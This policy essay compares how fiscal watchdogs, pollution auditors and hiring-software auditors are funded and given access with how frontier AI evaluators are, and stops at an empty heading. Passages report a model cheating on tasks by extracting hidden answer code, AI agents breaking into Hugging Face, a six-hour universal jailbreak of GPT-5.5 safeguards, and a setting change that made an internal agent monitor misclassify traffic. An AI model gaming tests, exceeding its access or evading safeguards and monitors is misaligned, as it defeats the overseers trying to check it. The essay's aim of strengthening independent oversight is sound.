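The least protected watchdogs get their money from within a ministry's budget. A bill to give Northern Ireland's Fiscal Council a basis in law would fund it this way. The Department of Finance would include the council's running costs in its own estimates, appoint the members and approve the terms on which the council hires staff. The OECD's *Northern Ireland Fiscal Council Bill*, a submission to the Northern Ireland Assembly, describes such a budget as vulnerable to political influence. A department that disliked a report could cut the council's money and present the cut as part of a general saving.

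The OECD recommended a separate budget line, which at least lets legislators see a cut and ask about it. Under Principle 4.1 in the OECD's general list, a watchdog's resources must also be in proportion to its mandate, and the government should publish the watchdog's budget and treat it like those of other independent bodies, such as audit offices. The OECD adds that multiyear funding commitments may give further protection from political pressure. Under a three-year settlement, a government angered by a report in the first year would have to wait two years to cut the watchdog's funding, or openly break its commitment. But the watchdog can run short of money if parliament gives it new work in the meantime.

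Ireland has taken the yearly funding decision away from ministers. Its Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2012 sets a ceiling on what the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council may spend. According to the council's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the ceiling began at €800,000 a year, and the Central Fund, the state's main account, meets the council's costs up to that amount. Parliament doesn't vote on this money each year, so a government that wanted to cut it would have to amend the Act. The ceiling rises with consumer prices but not with the council's workload. It still left room to spare in 2024, when the council drew €735,000 of a possible €971,000, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General's report on the council's accounts, *Irish Fiscal Advisory Council*.

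Few other countries go this far. The European Commission's *The capacity and tasks of independent fiscal institutions in the EU* (2025) gives three examples of legal guarantees. Malta must raise its watchdog's budget with inflation, Latvia must provide enough to fund a certain number of activities, and Portugal may reduce the budget only in exceptional circumstances that it can justify. Watchdogs' budgets in 2024 ranged from €100,000 for one of Luxembourg's two watchdogs to about €11 million in Spain, with a median of around €900,000. The median staff was 6.5 people, so a typical watchdog that loses the funding for one job loses about 15% of its staff.

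A government can also weaken a watchdog without cutting its budget. The European Commission found that some watchdogs spent much less than their allocation because they couldn't fill their posts. Many had to follow civil service pay scales, which put off good candidates, and slow hiring drove others away. An AI evaluator would find hiring even harder because it would compete with AI companies for staff.

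Some watchdogs are housed within another institution. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) describes how Austria's central bank hosts the country's Fiscal Advisory Council. The council's own appropriation was only €125,700 in 2024, but the bank also employs its six full-time-equivalent staff. This arrangement limits the finance ministry's influence but makes the council depend on the bank. A host institution can also put financial pressure on its watchdog, as in Canada's dispute over the funding of its parliamentary budget officer.

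### Spain's fee on the bodies it checks

Spain's fiscal authority, AIReF, charges the administrations it examines. Its founding law (BOE, 2013) requires the central state, the regions, local authorities and the social security system to pay a yearly supervision fee, but exempts the smallest local authorities. Each payer owes a percentage of the non-financial spending in its last approved budget. If the rate were 0.002%, a region that had budgeted €20 billion in such spending would owe €400,000, whatever AIReF had written about it. The money goes into AIReF's own accounts, and the law reserves it for AIReF's work.

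AIReF, Spain's fiscal watchdog, charges a fee to the governments it monitors. Funcas (2024), a Spanish research foundation, calls this arrangement unique and notes that most of the fee income comes from regional and local governments. The fee is the closest equivalent in public finance to a levy on AI companies to fund their evaluators, although the payers are public bodies spending taxpayers' money. A region has no right to withhold its fee because it dislikes a report. AIReF also charges for studies that administrations commission, and that income is less secure because a dissatisfied administration can stop ordering them.

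The central government has more influence than the other payers because it drafts the annual state budget law, which can change the fee rate. An OECD review of AIReF recommended more predictable funding and a check on whether the fee raised enough for AIReF's broad mandate. AIReF's published response (2018) classed the advice on predictability as a matter for other administrations, mainly the finance ministry, so AIReF had to ask a body it checks to correct the weakness.

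The 2014 order on paying the fee also caused problems with filing, deadlines and payment, and the Ministerio de Hacienda replaced it with *Orden HAC/1418/2025, de 4 de diciembre* (2025). Payers must now file electronically and pay within 45 days of the fee falling due on 1 January. They still calculate the amount themselves, but from public budgets that anybody can check. The levy suggested in Tech Policy Press would be based on AI companies' development spending, which is much harder to verify, so it would need either its own auditors or a base that is easier to check, such as total revenue.

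| Way of paying | Example | What it makes harder | What a government can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a ministry's budget | Northern Ireland's bill | Very little | Cut the money quietly |
| Separate budget line | Recommended by the OECD for Northern Ireland | A hidden cut | Make an open cut in any year |
| Multi-year commitment | Recommended by OECD principle 4.1 | Quick punishment for a report | Cut at renewal, or add work without money |
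| Statutory charge on central funds | Ireland | Any cut without a change in the law | Change the law, or let the work outgrow the ceiling |
| Fee on the bodies under review | Spain | Withholding by a single payer | Lower the rate in the yearly budget law |
| Money and staff from a host | Austria's Fiscal Advisory Council | Direct pressure from the finance ministry | Put pressure on the host |

### What the OECD's figures can show

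Strong financial protection is rare even in rich countries. Caldera Sánchez and colleagues report that 54% of the watchdogs in the OECD's database have a guaranteed separate budget line, and 41% are fully free to use their budget for hiring. Only 14%, or about six institutions, have multi-year funding guaranteed by law.

They also compare the groups of watchdogs on an OECD index of independence. The official forecasters score highest, with their largest lead on financial independence. But the index is partly made up of the features in the previous paragraph. Guaranteed multi-year funding itself raises a watchdog's score, so the score can't show that the funding made its reports more critical. The index is more useful for showing that protection needn't cost much, since Ireland's council scores well on financial independence despite its small staff.

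Caldera Sánchez and colleagues cite research that links adequate resources to better compliance with budget rules. But a government that respects its budget rules is probably also more willing to fund its watchdog properly. Guaranteed multi-year funding is so rare that even a before-and-after comparison would be unlikely to show clearly whether it improves compliance.

Austria offers one small piece of direct evidence. The Austrian Institute of Economic Research writes the economic forecast behind the government's budget, and gets about 40% of its income from membership fees, publications, research grants, contract work and similar sources. According to the European Commission, the country's Fiscal Advisory Council checked forecasts from 2005 to 2023 and found no systematic bias in the institute's work, or in the finance ministry's. So an institution can take a lot of outside money and still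 forecast without evident bias. However, a developer that pays for a review of its own model has an obvious reason to want a good result, while most of those who pay the institute have no such reason to want growth overestimated.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In Gujarat, a state in western India, factories that could pollute heavily must have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator each year. Traditionally, the factory chose and paid the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a study, done with the regulator, of what would happen if the factory did neither.

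The researchers studied 473 plants in and around Ahmedabad and Surat, and randomly put 233 of them under new rules for two years. Under these rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. Technical staff then revisited a random sample of the plants to repeat the auditor's measurements, a procedure known as a back-check. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings had been accurate. The other 240 plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors.

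Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, when 59% actually did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit. Carelessness is unlikely to explain this, because careless auditors would also report some plants as dirtier than they were. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The improvement remained when the researchers compared the same auditors' work under both sets of rules, so it didn't come simply from better auditors.

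Average pollution at the plants under the new rules also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish, so the more honest reports probably reduced pollution because the regulator could act on them. The regulator later adopted random assignment across the state.

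This is much stronger evidence than a comparison of independence scores, because plants were randomly assigned to the new rules. But the trial tested those rules as a package, so it can't show what central payment would have achieved alone. Back-checks might have kept auditors honest even if factories paid them, and auditors paid by the fund might have been lazy without back-checks. Anyone who cites Gujarat in favour of a pooled fund for AI should therefore include back-checks in the plan. Kalkar and colleagues include similar checks in theirs, using planted faults and repeat examinations of finished work.

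Back-checks will be harder for AI judgment than for chimney emissions. A second visit to a chimney takes a day and gives a second reading to compare with the first. Repeating a trial of an AI assistant in a benefits office could cost as much as the original. A cheaper back-check could rerun the system on a sample of saved cases and recalculate the statistics. This would catch invented results, but not an easy test that was honestly carried out. In Gujarat the regulator decided what auditors had to measure, whereas AI evaluators often decide that themselves, so a friendly evaluator can help a company a great deal by measuring the wrong thing.

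The bias may not be the same size for AI evaluators either. The auditors in Gujarat worked in a market where false reports were normal, while well-known AI evaluators have reputations to protect. But the incentive is the same, because each of the six companies that signed the White House accord will hire its own auditor. The accord includes neither random assignment nor back-checks.

### New York's hiring audits

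New York City already requires audits of one kind of AI judgment. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, employers that use certain software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must get a bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, or how highly it scores them. The employer or the software's vendor picks the auditor and pays the fee. The city's rules exclude auditors who helped build or use the software, or who work for or have a financial interest in either company.

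For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that applicants should receive. The researchers couldn't say how many of the other employers had broken the law, because it covers only software that plays a large enough part in the decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its software does.

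*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners. New York City's law did not clearly define which software it covered or who counted as an independent auditor, so auditors, vendors and employers decided among themselves what the terms meant in practice. In December 2025 New York's state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff rechecked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

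These reviews suggest that employers who pay for audits often control whether anyone else sees the results. An employer that gets a bad result can decide that the law doesn't cover its software after all, or not publish the result and hope that nobody checks. The reviews don't show whether auditors gave false results to please the employers who paid them, because none of the reviews measured the software's bias again.

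Selective publication can mislead the public even if every auditor is honest. Suppose 100 employers commission audits, and 30 of the audits find serious bias. The employers publish 65 of the 70 favorable reports but only 5 of the 30 unfavorable ones. Serious bias would then appear in 7% of the published reports, when the true rate was 30%. Central payment wouldn't correct this by itself. The auditor would also have to register each audit with the city before starting and send the city the results directly, so that a missing report would be obvious.

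New York would also be a good place to repeat the Gujarat trial. There are too few frontier developers to divide into two groups and compare, but thousands of employers buy hiring software. The city could assign and pay auditors for half of a sample of these employers, let the other half choose their own, and check both groups' results against the same records.

### Who pays for evaluations of frontier models

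Developers of frontier models usually pay for evaluation by doing it in-house. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation cited in 75 system cards, the safety reports that developers publish about their models. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 by outsiders, or roughly two per card. The same outside evaluators appear in different developers' cards, and developers fund some of the evaluators that assess them. Funding for the outside work comes from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is significantly more concentrated than expected by chance.

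These figures show who pays for evaluations, but not whether payment changed a result. They count each evaluation once, so a quick automated test counts as much as a study that took months. Developers write the system cards and could leave out an outside evaluation they disliked, as New York's employers could with an audit. The funding data include only what evaluators and funders disclose, so the true concentration could be higher or lower.

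Some concentration is unavoidable in such a small field, because a donor who wants to pay for independent tests of frontier models has few organisations to choose from. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) names METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular as examples of the few specialised private evaluators, alongside government bodies such as the British and American institutes.

How long the money lasts also matters. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) looks at evaluation in Africa, where projects by two AI organisations, Sunbird and Lelapa, show that a single grant can produce a very good evaluation. But models change after the grant ends, and unless something outlasts the project, the ability to evaluate them ends too. The paper calls for multi-year funding, dedicated computing power and authority over what to evaluate, which is close to the OECD's advice for fiscal watchdogs. An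 evaluator whose grant is about to run out also has a strong reason not to upset the people who might renew it.

Transluce is unusually open about its income. In 2025, 32% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. Transluce says that these were all unrestricted donations, that the companies themselves gave nothing, and that no funder may have editorial control. A donor therefore can't order a kinder report, but Transluce could still have a financial reason to soften one. Employees of AI companies often hold shares in their employer, so if a damaging report lowered the share price, they would have less to give the following year.

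If the donations did bias Transluce, the most likely sign would be gentler treatment of Anthropic than of its competitors, since Anthropic's employees have little to lose from a harsh report on OpenAI and might even gain from it. Evaluators with other donors could look for this bias by repeating some of Transluce's tests on several companies' models, but nobody appears to have done so. Without such a comparison, the donations justify checking the findings but not rejecting them.

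An evaluator's investments can also tie it to the industry. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the FrontierMath benchmark, holds part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. The group explains in *Support Us* that these belong to a diversified portfolio and that any gains pay for more of its work. Epoch AI therefore has more money to spend when AI shares rise, and its research can influence what investors think of AI. The sum may be small, though, and almost any broad share fund now includes AI companies. Transluce avoids this tie by holding no equity in AI developers.

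### Counting funders properly

A long list of donors can make an evaluator look more independent than it is. Economists measure concentration by squaring each share and adding up the squares. Take an invented evaluator with four funders, who provide 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of its income:

0.40² + 0.30² + 0.20² + 0.10² = 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30

A single funder would give a result of 1, and four equal funders would give 0.25. Dividing 1 by the result gives the number of equal funders that would provide the same diversification, here 1 ÷ 0.30, or about 3.3. This is lower than the evaluator's actual four funders because the largest pays much more than the smallest.

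Even 3.3 equal funders is too high a count if the funders' wealth comes from the same source. Suppose the two largest are foundations whose founders made their money at the same AI company and still hold most of it in that company's shares. If the company collapsed, 70% of the evaluator's income could disappear at once. Counting the two foundations as one source gives 0.70² + 0.20² + 0.10² = 0.54, or about 1.9 equal funders. If all four funders depended on that company, the evaluator would have only one source of money.

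Wealth from different AI companies is also partly linked, because the companies' values tend to rise and fall together. Let ρ be the correlation between the amounts the funders can give, from 0 if these vary independently to 1 if they always move together. If each funder's giving is equally unstable, the equivalent number of independent funders is 1 ÷ (0.30 + 0.70ρ). With ρ at 0.5, the four funders are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

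The counting method makes a large difference for Transluce. If a reader treats the donations from Anthropic employees as one source, their 32% share adds 0.32², or about 0.10, to the total. Suppose, for illustration, that ten employees gave equal amounts. Counting each donor separately would then add only about 0.01. Transluce helps its readers by grouping these donations by company, and other evaluators could do the same.

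No version of this number measures whether a funder can withdraw the money. Ireland's fiscal council is funded almost entirely by the state, so it would get the worst possible score of 1. Yet its funding is safer than that of an evaluator with ten donors who each decide every year whether to give again, because the Irish government would have to change a law to stop paying.

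## Whether developers can control evaluators through access

An evaluator can depend on AI companies even if it takes no money from them. METR isn't paid by the developers it assesses, but it can't test an unreleased model or read a company's incident logs without an invitation. The developer decides what the evaluator sees and for how long, what it may publish, and whether it can return. These decisions can make the published findings more favorable to the developer even if the evaluator is honest.

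Suppose a developer has millions of records of its AI agents at work, and 2% of them show serious misconduct. An evaluator who reads 150 records picked at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one. If time runs out after 30 records, the chance falls to 45%. If the evaluator reads all 150, but the developer supplies them from a department where only 0.2% are bad, the chance is 26%. Under either restriction, an evaluator who finds no misconduct can truthfully report that, and readers may conclude that none occurred.

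Developers can also influence reviews through their choice of whom to invite, though this works more slowly. A developer that keeps inviting the milder evaluators will end up with mild reviews, even if no evaluator softens a review in the hope of being invited back.

### How fiscal watchdogs get their information

Under the OECD's sixth principle, a country should guarantee in law that its watchdog gets all relevant information in good time, including the methods and assumptions behind the government's budget, because the government usually knows more than the watchdog. The information should be free, or the watchdog's budget should cover its cost. Legislation should also define any limits on access, such as those protecting taxpayers' records or national defence, so that a ministry can't invent one when it receives an awkward request.

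Britain's Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 gives the Office for Budget Responsibility a right to the government information it reasonably needs. An Act can't settle day-to-day details, so the office also has a memorandum of understanding with the Treasury and the departments that run taxes and benefits, setting out who supplies what, and when. The OECD recommends such memoranda to reaffirm the legal right, not to replace it.

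Some watchdogs also benefit from a "comply or explain" duty. In Spain, an administration that departs from a recommendation by the fiscal watchdog, AIReF, has to give its reasons. The duty doesn't cover requests for data, but it would suit them just as well.

Spain also shows how a government can obstruct a right the law already grants. AIReF was entitled to information from the start, but the government dropped its rule about intermediaries and "auxiliary" information only after AIReF went to court in 2016. An intermediary adds delay and can learn what the watchdog is working on, and almost anything could count as auxiliary. The legal right eventually helped, but only because AIReF was willing to sue a government it would still have to work with.

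The OECD's principles also say that the budget calendar should leave the watchdog enough time for analysis, that the release dates of its major reports should be formally fixed, and that it should publish its main work in its own name. AI evaluators have few of these protections.

### Approval before publication

In June 2026 METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR disclosed in a note at the top that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. OpenAI had given METR the finished model, a version without safeguards, the model's written reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about risks.

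METR said in a footnote that it had an informal understanding that OpenAI's review would check only for confidential information, and that the review had not led it to change any conclusions or soften any wording. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

Non-public information mattered here because METR's own measurements were inconclusive. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, it estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about 11 hours. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate rose above 270 hours. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these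 figures robust. It based its reassuring conclusion that the model was not far beyond its rivals partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

OpenAI's usual terms are stricter than that informal understanding. The contract excerpts it released in November 2025 require approval before publication and treat both the evaluator's work and the terms of the agreement as confidential. An evaluator would therefore need OpenAI's permission even to tell readers which restrictions it had accepted. Under one excerpt, most of the confidentiality ends after two years, but by then OpenAI will probably have replaced the model several times.

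METR's note is a good example of disclosure, and nothing suggests that OpenAI abused its power. But a finance ministry with the same power could block any conclusion its watchdog drew from unpublished tax data, and few people would call that watchdog independent.

### The untested safeguards of GPT-5.5

An evaluator can also lose the chance to test the version that matters. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how the institute examined GPT-5.5 around the time of its release and found it the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks. OpenAI was still releasing it to the public, relying on safeguards to make it refuse dangerous requests from ordinary users.

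The institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around the safeguards for many requests rather than just one. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own tests confirmed the fix. The institute could not properly test the final version, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the new safeguards worked.

A developer that sets its own release date can leave an evaluator without a final check without ever refusing one. Transformer does not accuse OpenAI of refusing a test, and the new safeguards may well have been good. Under a rule based on the OECD's advice on the budget calendar, a developer would have to give an outsider a set number of days to attack a repaired safeguard before releasing it.

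### Moving evaluators inside the company

Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that even a perfect test of the finished model comes too late. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during internal testing, long before the final checks. A company's monitors and procedures also affect the risk, and an evaluator who only exchanges messages with a model can't examine them.

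*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early attempts to give outside evaluators closer access to developers' systems. In one, a METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. METR found that changing a single setting would make the system misclassify the agents' traffic, and the monitors would then be much less likely to check it. METR thought the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is a strong argument for giving outside evaluators internal access.

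The investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in had tighter limits. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had six days on site. They couldn't question the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly, and they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI did supply fuller transcripts when the investigators asked.

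In September, both companies promised evaluators employee-like access. Within days, the AI Evaluator Forum published its letter on minimum conditions. Besides the terms described earlier, the signatories wanted narrower non-disclosure agreements and prompt, unfiltered contact with company boards. They also said embedding evaluators should add to wider public transparency, not replace it. Four days after the letter, OpenAI published its own principles. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these included time for the company to fix problems before the findings were published.

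In October, Anthropic said it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. A month later, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, but OpenAI's terms were narrower.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour, over six weeks | A handful of models; OpenAI decides on requests for more access; no published results on internal-only models |
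| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, using six people over four months | Selected models and records; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a separate test of its monitors planned | The first phase covers one training run |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

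Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that access under the pilot is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but says it doesn't meet the promise Sam Altman made on 12 September. By early December, Apollo's head of research had complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If so, Apollo may be unable to say whether OpenAI's models would act against people or whether the safeguards would detect it.

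### Disputes over what embedded evaluators may publish

OpenAI's pilots give evaluators more control over what they publish than its older contracts did. Transluce has editorial control over its report, and OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove something simply because it is unfavourable. Both evaluators are also allowed to explain how redactions affected their conclusions. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and considers it essential.

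The restriction on internal-only models is harder to defend. Transluce will examine at least one such model but may publish results only about released ones. OpenAI has a commercial reason to keep its future products secret. But the Hugging Face break-in involved models inside the company, and a public report that excludes internal-only models will omit some of the most important findings. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, will get the full report. That is better than showing it to no one, but a fiscal watchdog that could report its worst findings only to a committee close to the finance ministry would have little influence on voters.

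Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes. The rule has a fair purpose, since an engineer may misremember or exaggerate in casual conversation. But employees often reveal problems that the documents leave out, and the rule lets OpenAI decide whether such remarks count as evidence. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to attest to something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

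### The records needed to evaluate judgment in use

Nearly all of this access concerns the model and the company that built it. To evaluate an AI system's real-world judgment, an evaluator also needs to know what happened after people used its advice, which the developer often doesn't know.

If a benefits office uses an AI assistant to help decide claims, its usage records should show what the assistant recommended and whether the official followed it. Outcome records would show whether the claimant really qualified, and appeals would show which refusals a tribunal reversed. Staff might also have filed incident reports when the assistant invented a rule or mixed up two people. The office or the tribunal would hold most of these records, and the evaluator would have to link them case by case.

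No single type of record is enough to show how often an AI assistant is wrong. Suppose the assistant recommends refusing 1,000 claims, is wrong about 200 of them, and the office follows its advice every time. If 100 people appeal and 60 win because their refusals were wrong, the appeal records show 60 mistakes. The other 140 are among the 900 refusals that nobody challenged. An evaluator could estimate the error rate in that group by having experienced officials review a random sample, and would find about 16 mistakes in 100 files. An evaluator who could see only the appeals would miss most of the errors, especially those affecting people who don't know how to appeal.

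This gives the organisation using the system a veto as well. The office may fear bad publicity, or it may have a contract that forbids testing, like the one the law school nearly signed. Embedding evaluators with the developer does little to help, and the access demanded in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter excludes customers' sensitive data. That exemption protects privacy, but it also covers many of the records that show whether the advice was good. RegLab could run its trial of an unemployment-claims assistant because it worked directly with the labour departments.

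### Designing a test without controlling what it runs on

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, published in November 2026, offers the PAAI framework (power, access, adequacy and independence) for analysing this kind of dependence. Power has two parts. Design authority is control over what a test measures and how to score it. Infrastructure authority is control over the computers, data, money and model access that the test needs. An evaluator with complete design authority may still be unable to run the test, or to repeat it a year later.

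The study applied the framework to twelve African evaluation projects and to three joint tests by an international network of government AI institutes. In a joint test of AI agents in July 2025, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. But the lead institute supplied the scoring tools and, according to the published records, ran those tasks. Automated scoring was least reliable for three languages, including Kiswahili. The Kenyan staff were well placed to notice scoring errors but had little control over the tools that made them.

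Kenya's income doesn't fully explain this, since Canada has no documented role in running the models either. The records can't show whether either country wanted a larger role. In the African projects, teams that controlled only the design reached partial independence at most. This result follows partly from the definition, because the researchers count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. The distinction between designing a test and running it is still useful, and they plan to apply it to evaluators in richer countries.

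METR and Transluce are probably in much the same position as those African teams. They design many of their own tests, but the developer controls the unreleased model, the logs and often the computing power. A developer could end an evaluation by switching off an account, without ever interfering with the design of the tests.

More money would solve only part of this. One of the projects, a study of fetal ultrasound scans from five African countries, ran on a single consumer graphics card, but the hospitals that supplied the scans lacked authority over the evaluation and some of the expertise and institutional support. An evaluator can avoid depending on developers by downloading a model with public weights and running it on its own machines. But the strongest models don't have public weights, and a downloaded copy doesn't come with records of how people use it.

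### Good reasons for keeping things from evaluators

Developers have legitimate secrets. Anthropic says that some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of its computing power and training are commercially sensitive. Charnock and colleagues add that remote access can expose passwords and keys. An attacker might use them to copy a model or remove its safety controls.

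These risks mostly justify controlling where evaluators work and what they take out of the building. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, its inspectors use a lockable room and have read-only access to the bank's systems. AI companies could supply laptops, record what evaluators open, and keep them away from unrelated projects. They could also ask for a cooling-off period before an evaluator joins a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. Under such a rule, an evaluator might be less likely to take secrets to a rival than an ordinary employee, who may be free to join one immediately.

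Evaluators need to take similar precautions to protect privacy. Researchers who study sensitive health records often work inside a secure system, and someone checks their results before releasing them. The same arrangement would let an evaluator link benefit claims to appeals and publish only the totals.

The legal risk to companies is harder to address. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that volunteers for a thorough review may likewise create evidence for someone who sues it, a risk that a competitor can avoid by refusing. This discourages developers from volunteering, but the best remedy is to require reviews of every developer. Charnock and colleagues also mention an exit clause that would let a developer withdraw before the findings are published. That would serve the public badly, since developers could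 allow favorable reviews to be published and withdraw from the others.

### Legal rights, deadlines and published refusals

A legal right to information would do the most to limit developers' control over evaluators. It would cover developers that never volunteer information, and a law could extend it to organisations that use AI systems for important decisions. The Spanish case shows that such a right needs enforcement and that officials can undermine it through the procedure for making requests. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies appoint a liaison to coordinate an evaluator's work, which would save time. But if every request had to go through the liaison, the liaison could become an obstacle, as AIReF's intermediary did.

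Review periods should have an end date. A developer could have, say, 30 days to correct errors and ask for specific redactions, after which the evaluator would publish without the developer's approval. Software security researchers often give companies 90 days to fix a flaw, but that would be too long for many AI evaluations because the developer may have released another model by then. If a fix took longer, the evaluator could withhold the dangerous details and still report on time that a serious problem remained.

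Reporting refusals needs no new law. Transluce has promised to publish what it asked OpenAI for, what OpenAI declined, and how that affected its conclusions. A refusal is hard to interpret by itself, however, because a developer with nothing to hide may also refuse. Suppose readers think there is a 20% chance that some set of records contains evidence of a serious problem. Developers whose records contain such evidence refuse 80% of the time, and the others refuse 30% of the time to protect trade secrets. After a refusal, the chance of a problem rises to

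(0.20 × 0.80) ÷ (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.30) = 0.16 ÷ 0.40 = 40%.

Suppose a law limits the permitted reasons for refusal, as the OECD recommends for governments, and developers with no problem to hide refuse only 5% of the time. If those with one still refuse 80% of the time, the chance that a developer who refuses has a problem rises to 0.16 ÷ 0.20, or 80%. If they stop refusing, the evaluator gets the records.

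Charnock and colleagues propose a voluntary version of this rule. A developer would have to either give evaluators whatever access they asked for or tell them its specific reason for refusing. This "comply or explain" rule would be stronger if evaluators could publish the explanation.

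## Whether law protects an evaluator from its own government

A parliament can give an evaluator a budget and a right to information, but a later parliament can take both away. Fiscal watchdogs are a good test of how much the law helps, because their ordinary work embarrasses the people who can change the law. Hungary's government dismantled a well-protected watchdog soon after the watchdog criticised a budget. Sweden's watchdog had weaker protection but survived a quarrel with the finance minister. Canada's has outlasted several governments, but in 2026 it went seven weeks without a head.

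### Hungary and Sweden

Hungary's parliament created a Fiscal Council in late 2008, shortly after the International Monetary Fund and the European Union lent the country money to get through the financial crisis. The council had strong formal protections. Parliament elected its three members for nine years, longer than two parliamentary terms, and they had their own team of analysts. The chair was George Kopits, a former IMF economist.

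Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party won a two-thirds majority in April 2010. That autumn the council criticised the government's 2011 budget, and the governing majority responded by cutting off the council's staff funding and rewriting the law. From 2011 the council consisted of a chair chosen by the country's president, the governor of the central bank and the head of the State Audit Office. The first chair, Zsigmond Járai, had been finance minister in an earlier Orbán government. Kopits and his colleagues lost posts that should have lasted until 2018. In 2021 the council had three full-time staff and a budget of about $456,000, according to Caldera Sánchez and colleagues.

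Under the constitution that took effect in 2012, parliament needs the new council's consent to pass a budget, a legal power the old council never had. The requirement is meant to keep the budget within the constitutional debt limit. But a veto doesn't help much if the people who hold it are close to the government or have too few analysts to check the figures. The head of the State Audit Office holds one of the council's three seats. SGI's *Horizontal Accountability* (2024), part of an international comparison of governments, reports that critics accuse the office of political bias and see it as complementing the government rather than overseeing it.

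A stronger statute would hardly have saved the old council, because a party with two-thirds of the seats could change even the constitution. The law did make Orbán's government act openly, but criticism from abroad didn't bring the old council back.

Sweden's Fiscal Policy Council, which began work in 2007, operates under a government ordinance, so ministers can rewrite its instructions without asking parliament. When the council criticised the government's policies, the finance minister, Anders Borg, publicly questioned its funding. Caldera Sánchez and colleagues name Sweden and Canada as countries where politicians have cut a watchdog's budget or threatened to. But the Swedish council kept working, and in 2020 it had five full-time staff and a budget of about $911,000, roughly twice the Hungarian council's 2021 budget.

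Even a threat that the minister never carries out may lead the watchdog to write a milder report next time. Still, the council with the weaker legal protection did better. The most likely explanation is that a Swedish government that closed its council could expect a fight with the opposition, the press and the country's economists, while Orbán's government could safely ignore its critics. The OECD's first principle is that a lasting watchdog needs commitment from across the political spectrum. Two countries aren't enough to prove it, but they suggest that a law protects a watchdog only while the government would suffer politically for breaking or changing that law.

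### Canada's early disputes and the 2017 reform

Canada's Parliament created the post of Parliamentary Budget Officer in 2006, when many people doubted the government's figures. Unusually, the official forecasts had been too pessimistic. They had repeatedly underestimated the surplus, while major programmes ran over budget, according to the OECD's 2026 review of the office.

At first, the office fought over access to information, ran short of money and staff, and clashed with the Library of Parliament, which housed it. The budget officer also served "at pleasure", so the government could dismiss him without giving a reason.

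Legislators changed this in 2017. The budget officer became an independent officer of Parliament with a seven-year term, and the government can now dismiss the officer only for cause and at the request of both houses. The reform also improved the office's access to information and made it responsible for costing parties' election promises. According to the OECD's *The work of the Canadian Parliamentary Budget Officer*, the office has an annual budget of C$7.87 million and about 40 staff, more than double the levels before the reform.

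Some of the new money pays for new work rather than extra protection. During the 2025 election the office completed 92 costings in 35 days, and its analysts say they are now under pressure all year.

### The interim appointment

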